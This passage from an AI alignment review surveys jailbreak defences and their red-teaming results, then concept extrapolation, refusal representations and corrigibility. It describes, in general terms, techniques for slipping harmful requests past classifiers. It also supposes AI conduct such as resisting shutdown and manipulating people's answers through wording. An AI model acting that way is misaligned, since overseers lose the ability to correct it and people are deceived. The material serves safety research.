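| DRO | 16.2% | 85.4% | 33.9% |
| DDPO | 0.7% | 95.8% | 53.9% |

RPO stopped most attacks, but it made Vicuna refuse nearly nine in ten of the harmless prompts and left its general knowledge score close to what guessing would give on a test with four options per question. On another model, OpenChat, none of the three older methods got the attackers' success rate below 60%, while DDPO reduced it to 1.0%.

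The advantage seems to come from adapting to each prompt. When Obidov and colleagues trained a fixed addition on the same data and inserted it at the same point in Vicuna, 47.2% of attacks worked. DDPO also takes little compute to run, since it needs no second language model. But the tests used nine standard kinds of harmful prompt, none designed specifically to defeat DDPO, and the largest model had only 13 billion parameters.

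### Trained classifiers

Developers can also train a model to recognise harmful conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* learn from artificial examples based on written rules, and the tested versions cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first version increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. A public contest to break the first version produced one *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on most questions in a subject.

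In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in an earlier design that used separate classifiers for prompts and responses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent on its own. The new *exchange classifier* reads the response together with the prompt, which makes both tricks harder.

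Exchange classification was more accurate but used 50% more compute, so the team added a first stage that needs less. In the final system, a simple probe checks the internal activity that the chatbot already produces. A separate classifier examines the exchange only if the probe flags it as suspicious, which happened in about 5.5% of real traffic. The system then combines the two scores.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real queries refused |
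|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in cost. The final system would add less than 1% to the cost of running the chatbot if the older design added about 23.7%. DATDP, by contrast, needs at least five separate pieces of written reasoning for every prompt. Its smaller evaluator uses 25, although 12 would have worked nearly as well.

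Refusals fell by less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first version's original tests, but their own figure for the older design is 0.073%. Even so, 0.05% is only one refusal in 2,000 queries, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. The classifiers also have an easier task than DATDP in one respect, because they cover only a few kinds of weapon, while DATDP is meant to block anything dangerous.

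The evidence on security is strong in one respect but limited in another. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system. Unlike DATDP's test prompts, these attempts were designed to get past the defence. The testers found no universal jailbreak that answered all eight target questions in enough detail.

But the rate in the last row of the table is based on a single serious weakness. At the older design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the contest also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

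Cunningham and colleagues also provide direct evidence about correlated errors. They found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This suggests that DATDP would work better if a different kind of detector replaced some of its repeated judgements.

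### Safeguards in late 2026

Outside tests show that protection varies widely between developers. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four leading models' safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, but not those of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

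Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Even the lower figure is uncomfortable if attackers can keep trying, because if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once about half the time.

Stricter screening hinders people with good reasons to ask. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, complains that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on answering harmless requests as well as on refusing harmful ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

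Developers no longer rely on screening alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists blocking safeguards alongside alignment training, isolated test environments and monitoring. Monitoring is particularly useful against attacks that depend on repetition, because a provider that keeps records can detect hundreds of attempts by the same user, which an evaluator that sees one prompt at a time can't.

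## The assumptions that connect these methods

Armstrong and Gorman treat the red eggs, the moved coin, the tampered sensors and the semi-sentient teddy bears as cases of one problem that a single skill might solve. This approach works only if the intended goal is easy to find among the candidates and models already know roughly what people mean. Someone must also be able to recognise the right answer, and lessons from small experiments must apply to moral concepts. The evidence for these assumptions is uneven, and people who accept them all can still doubt that concept extrapolation is nearly enough for alignment.

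### Is the intended goal near the top of the list?

An AI has to connect the label "happy" to happy people rather than to the images that carry the label. Philosophers use the term *symbol grounding* for linking symbols to the things they stand for.

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong's example was the AI that learns from videos of happy people. Making more such videos fits its training best, but Armstrong believes that making people happy comes a close second. A good model of the world already includes people outside the videos, who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad, so the AI needs little extra information to interpret the rewards as being about them. In terms of the compression account, the long description of a person is already in the AI's world model, and the goal only has to refer to it.

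If this is right, designers could rule out the video goal and then show the AI some happy people, without defining "human" or "happiness". If it is only partly right, they would need more training data. Armstrong wanted to test this unproven belief with both theory and experiments.

"Happy people" may be a better candidate than the moons of Jupiter, but "people who look happy on camera" and "people who say they are happy" are close alternatives. Both also use the AI's existing concept of a person, and a drug or a threat could satisfy either. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, report a more general objection from the philosopher Marcus Arvan. He argues that a finite set of observations always fits infinitely many misaligned functions, so a model that looks aligned will very probably turn out to follow one of them.

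Arvan counts the candidate rules, but should consider how much weight training gives to each one. Infinitely many rules also fit every sunrise so far, and we don't conclude that tomorrow's sunrise is unlikely. Armstrong's argument is vulnerable to the same objection, because training can favour one rule so strongly that the others never appear, as with Teney and colleagues' collages.

ACE provides the best evidence for Armstrong's view, since it found both the facial expression and the written word, and both the coin and the end of the level. But researchers built those tests around two features and asked for two candidates, so the results don't show how highly the intended goal would rank with data from ordinary life.

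### Knowing what is harmful and acting on it

If an AI already has the human concept, designers only need to make the AI act on it. Language models are good for testing this because they learn from so much human writing. Researchers have mostly studied harmfulness.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in models' internal activity. The harmfulness direction appears at the end of the user's request, and the refusal direction appears slightly later, in the standard text that follows every request. Adding either direction while the model processes a harmless request can make the model refuse.

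To separate them, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". It normally replied "No" to harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally didn't. They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement, while the refusal direction mostly just triggers a refusal.

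A reader of their online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, asked whether "No" counted as an answer or a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly producing refusal words. If so, the test is weaker than it looks, because a direction that favours the word "No" would keep the reply at "No" regardless of the model's assessment.

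Their other results are harder to explain away. Training a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its internal judgement of them. A detector based on that judgement correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically for screening.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a lot of online text, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in languages with very little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. Yet a harmfulness direction learned from the first group of languages also separated harmful requests from harmless ones in the second, usually well.

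The scores had shifted downwards, so fewer harmful requests scored high enough to be refused. Suppose a model refuses anything that scores above 5. If harmful and harmless requests score about 7 and 2 in English but 4 and 1 in Yoruba, they are still easy to tell apart in Yoruba, but the model refuses neither. Adding more of the harmfulness direction restored many, but not all, of the missing refusals.

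*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) follows OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released versions from many stages of its training. The model's representation of moral content formed early in pretraining, and later training rotated it once without rebuilding it. Refusal was mostly new, since the final refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest precursor in the pretrained model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero and hardly affected the model's moral judgements.

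Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the internal activity between matched requests to find out what refusal depends on. About three-quarters of what it depends on lay outside the moral representation. But this test covered only one model and 42 pairs of requests, and Llama's refusals seemed to draw on moral content much more broadly. Recognition can also fail along with refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that some jailbreaks keep a model from recognising the harm until it has started to answer.

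Such directions may well not represent harm at all. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on data similar to their training data. On a new set of harmful requests, one Llama probe's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 29.0%. The team then made harmful requests harmless while keeping their phrasing, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of the harmless versions. They had apparently learned to detect the phrasing of harmful requests, much as a classifier trained to recognise wolves can learn to detect snow instead.

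This objection has less force against the steering experiments, where adding a direction changed what the model did. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on two other collections of prompts. With Gemma, the best classifier was over 90% accurate on both. With Llama, a similar classifier was only 77% and 71% accurate, even when given an example from the new data; guessing would be 50% accurate. So the claim that models recognise harm and fail to act on it is well supported for some models but doubtful for others.

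When Llama was used as an evaluator in DATDP, it recognised the danger in nearly all the prompts that had jailbroken it as a chatbot. This is behavioural evidence that Llama can recognise the danger, but it doesn't show that the model did so while answering. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models use largely separate sets of weights to produce harmful answers, detect harm and explain it. A model may therefore use knowledge as an evaluator that it doesn't use as a chatbot.

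Harmfulness is also an easy case because people have written so much about it. For the teddy bears, there may be no settled human concept for a model to have learned.

### Someone to ask

It is usually easier to recognise the right answer than to specify it in advance. For ACE in CoinRun, a single question about two images was enough. In an email exchange that the alignment researcher Nate Soares published, Armstrong suggested that when an algorithm asks such a question, for example about a smiling face marked "SAD", people can also see which goals it is comparing, even if they don't know exactly which features it uses.

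This assumes that the person has a view and that asking doesn't change it. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gave a reason to doubt both assumptions when he said that people's feelings about equality depend heavily on the situation. Someone who chooses the right story and presents it in the right way can make almost any behaviour seem fair. An AI that chose the story could therefore rig the answer.

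Rohin Shah, the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, proposed a procedure for cases where people's answers depend on the order of the questions. The AI should ask people how they want it to ask. If that doesn't settle it, the AI should pick an option at random or take an average. Suppose people approve of a plan 70% of the time when they hear its benefits first and 30% of the time when they hear its costs first. An AI that seeks approval will start with the benefits. If a coin toss decides the order, approval averages 50% and the AI can't raise it by choosing the order. This prevents one kind of manipulation, but the 50% average still isn't people's considered opinion of the plan.

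Another reader suggested that the AI send people a record of its internal state instead of wording a message itself. People would examine the record with interpretability tools before editing the AI's goals. This would work only if they could understand the record using those tools.

Replacing the person with a language model doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that most never define values and that researchers increasingly use models as judges. A model may give more consistent answers than a person, but somebody still has to check that it has extended the values correctly.

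The assumption is therefore sound in the coin and wolf examples, where people already know what they mean, but it is weakest for new moral questions, where the AI most needs an answer.

### From smiling faces to legal equality

In the interview, Daniel Filan asked whether work on the HappyFaces photographs would reveal much about extrapolating a concept like legal equality. Armstrong said it might, but that the only way to find out was to try. Besides yielding the insight about unlabelled data, the image experiments had shown that standard training methods could work, which hadn't been clear beforehand.

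Armstrong used images as a toy problem for building a theory, as imaginary falling cannonballs had been used for relativity. He did not expect a method to work on a superintelligent AI just because it worked on images, so confidence in the theory would need other support as well.

Legal equality is Armstrong's example of a successful moral extrapolation. People have many urges towards fairness, which often conflict. Equality before the law keeps some of them, drops others, and permits a great deal of inequality in wealth and status. It is also much simpler than the urges it came from. Yet people who started again from the same urges might arrive at a quite different principle and organise a society around it. Filan took this to mean that a concept can have several successful extrapolations, and asked whether we have to pick one. Armstrong thought not, because we can act cautiously across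 several.

The example shows the limits of the comparison with images. ACE looks for features that separate in new data, and a similar method might find many strands in people's ideas of fairness. But creating legal equality also meant deciding which strands to give up. Researchers can score an algorithm on HappyFaces against two labellings they know to be correct, but nobody has correct answers for equality. Our opinion of legal equality comes from living in societies that adopted it.

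Some moral concepts have survived because the world happened to contain few borderline cases. Armstrong pointed out that human rights were fairly easy to extend because there is a clear gap between humans and other animals, and that some of the fiercest disputes are about embryos and fetuses, where the boundary is unclear. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, the concept would be much harder to apply. One of Armstrong's suggestions was to avoid creating such borderline cases. A company can decide not to make semi-sentient teddy bears, for example, though an image classifier has no similar control over the photographs it is given.

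Rob Bensinger, who took part in the exchange that Soares published, thought making image classifiers more cautious had little in common with making a very powerful AI safe. Bensinger compared them to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. Researchers have since extended ACE from images to a game and to text, so the method carries over to some extent. But they knew the correct answers in all of these tasks.

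### How much must a safe AI know about values?

Armstrong begins his argument that concept extrapolation is necessary with a modest task. Yudkowsky imagines asking a very powerful AI to put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate, without doing anything drastic to the rest of the world. Some researchers hope to solve this kind of problem first and add human values later.

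Armstrong argues that the AI needs human values from the start, because they determine what counts as drastic. Suppose the AI calculates that its work has shifted the Earth's balance very slightly, which will noticeably alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would affect much less mass. People hardly care about the orbits and care enormously about survival, but that ranking can't be derived from physics. The AI will also meet situations unlike its training examples, so it must extend this ranking to them.

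Shah accepted that a safe AI needs some information about human values but thought this was a weak conclusion, because even GPT-3 already contained a lot of that information. The AI could simply do what a well-motivated human assistant would do. Another reader gave the example of someone called Alice, who asks her assistant to help where it can and to do nothing when in doubt. The assistant needs a good sense of what people find acceptable, but not a complete account of what Alice would want in every possible world.

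Armstrong replied that doing nothing isn't always neutral. Suppose the assistant knows that its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people use, and that both would lead to a world unlike any it has experienced. Shah answered that the assistant should explain this to the humans and let them choose.

For ordinary tasks, Shah's position is the stronger one. A weaker version of the necessity claim still holds, which is that a powerful AI must extend some human concepts, such as "harm" and "acceptable", beyond its training, though it may not need to extend all of them.

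### Values that don't keep up

An AI that has extrapolated human values correctly must also pursue them. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argued that this is the hard part, because capabilities generalise further than values.

Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done. These lessons share a simple logic that applies across tasks, just as the same arithmetic applies to every pile of apples, so a system that has learned enough of them can suddenly become good at tasks far outside its training. But good reasoning is useful for almost any goal, so nothing similar pulls the system's goals towards the ones its designers intended. Better reasoning may even undo earlier safety training. For example, a system that has learned to accept being shut down may come to understand that it can't achieve its goals once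 it is off, and so stop accepting it.

The main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors whose hunger and sexual desire led them to pass on their genes. When humans became able to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

One commenter objected that any solution will rely on some difference between evolution and AI training, so we can't use the analogy to predict which proposals will fail. One promising difference is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have connected to their motives, whereas OLMo-3 represented moral content before its developers trained it as an assistant.

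The same commenter asked why a system would become single-minded about its goals before, or at about the same time as, it became superhuman at science. Two abilities can share a logic and still arrive at very different times, just as matter and energy are equivalent but humans who learn to harness huge amounts of energy still can't make much matter from it. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much people will supervise the AI, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

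Soares isn't reassured when language models answer moral questions well, because understanding values is a capability and doesn't guarantee acting on them. The experiments on refusal support this distinction, since a model can represent harm and still help to cause it. But the position is hard to test. Soares admits that it predicts little further warning before the leap, so sceptics may not be persuaded until it is too late.

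Armstrong proposes tying an AI's goal to its model of the world, so that the AI revises both at once. In the exchange with Soares, Armstrong wrote that "capability increases should lead immediately to alignment increases", or at least to changes in alignment. Gorman agreed that AI doesn't gain a strong understanding of values as easily as it gains capabilities, and hoped that some methods for teaching values would carry over to more powerful systems.

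Soares thought understanding model splintering could be promising. He called asking for labels on ambiguous data a "shallow" idea, though worth using. Asking for labels helps to specify a concept but doesn't make a powerful AI pursue it, which is a strong objection to the "almost sufficient" claim. In CoinRun, ACE produced a better reward function, then engineers trained a simple agent on it. The agent had no understanding of its training and no way to resist it. Neither Soares nor Armstrong and Gorman have shown whether the same step would work with a powerful AI.

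### Accepting correction

Other researchers would first build an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, a property called *corrigibility*. Soares thinks building corrigibility is plausibly much easier than giving an AI the whole of human values, because deferring to the people in charge is a simpler idea than ethics. But he also thinks nobody knows how to make a very powerful AI reliably pursue even a goal as simple as producing diamond, which is only carbon atoms in a particular arrangement.

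Armstrong regards corrigibility as a case of concept extrapolation. People have experience with well-intentioned human assistants, and a corrigible AI would extend the concept of such an assistant to one far more capable than any human. How to extend it isn't obvious. A good human assistant asks before making a big decision, but an AI that can predict the answer to every possible wording of the question may follow that rule and still make the decision itself by choosing the wording.

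The two approaches also handle correction differently. Many proposals for corrigibility replace the AI's old goal with a new one, so they have to stop the AI from defending the old goal or trying to cause the change. Armstrong would prefer an AI that is uncertain about its goal and treats a correction as evidence about it. Such an AI has a reason to listen, but it also needs to know when people's corrections are reliable. Armstrong noted that this would be easy if the AI already knew what people really valued, but it is still trying to learn that.

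Changing preferences are a problem for both approaches. Shah gave the example of an AI that injects someone with heroin because it predicts that they will then want more. An assistant that defers to people must know not to create the approval it seeks, so it needs at least a concept of legitimate influence. That is far less than a complete theory of what people value, and people could correct many of the assistant's other mistakes as they appeared. Corrigibility therefore seems the more realistic first target, although achieving it would require some concept extrapolation. Mistakes about what counts as correction would be the most dangerous, because they could leave people unable to fix the others.
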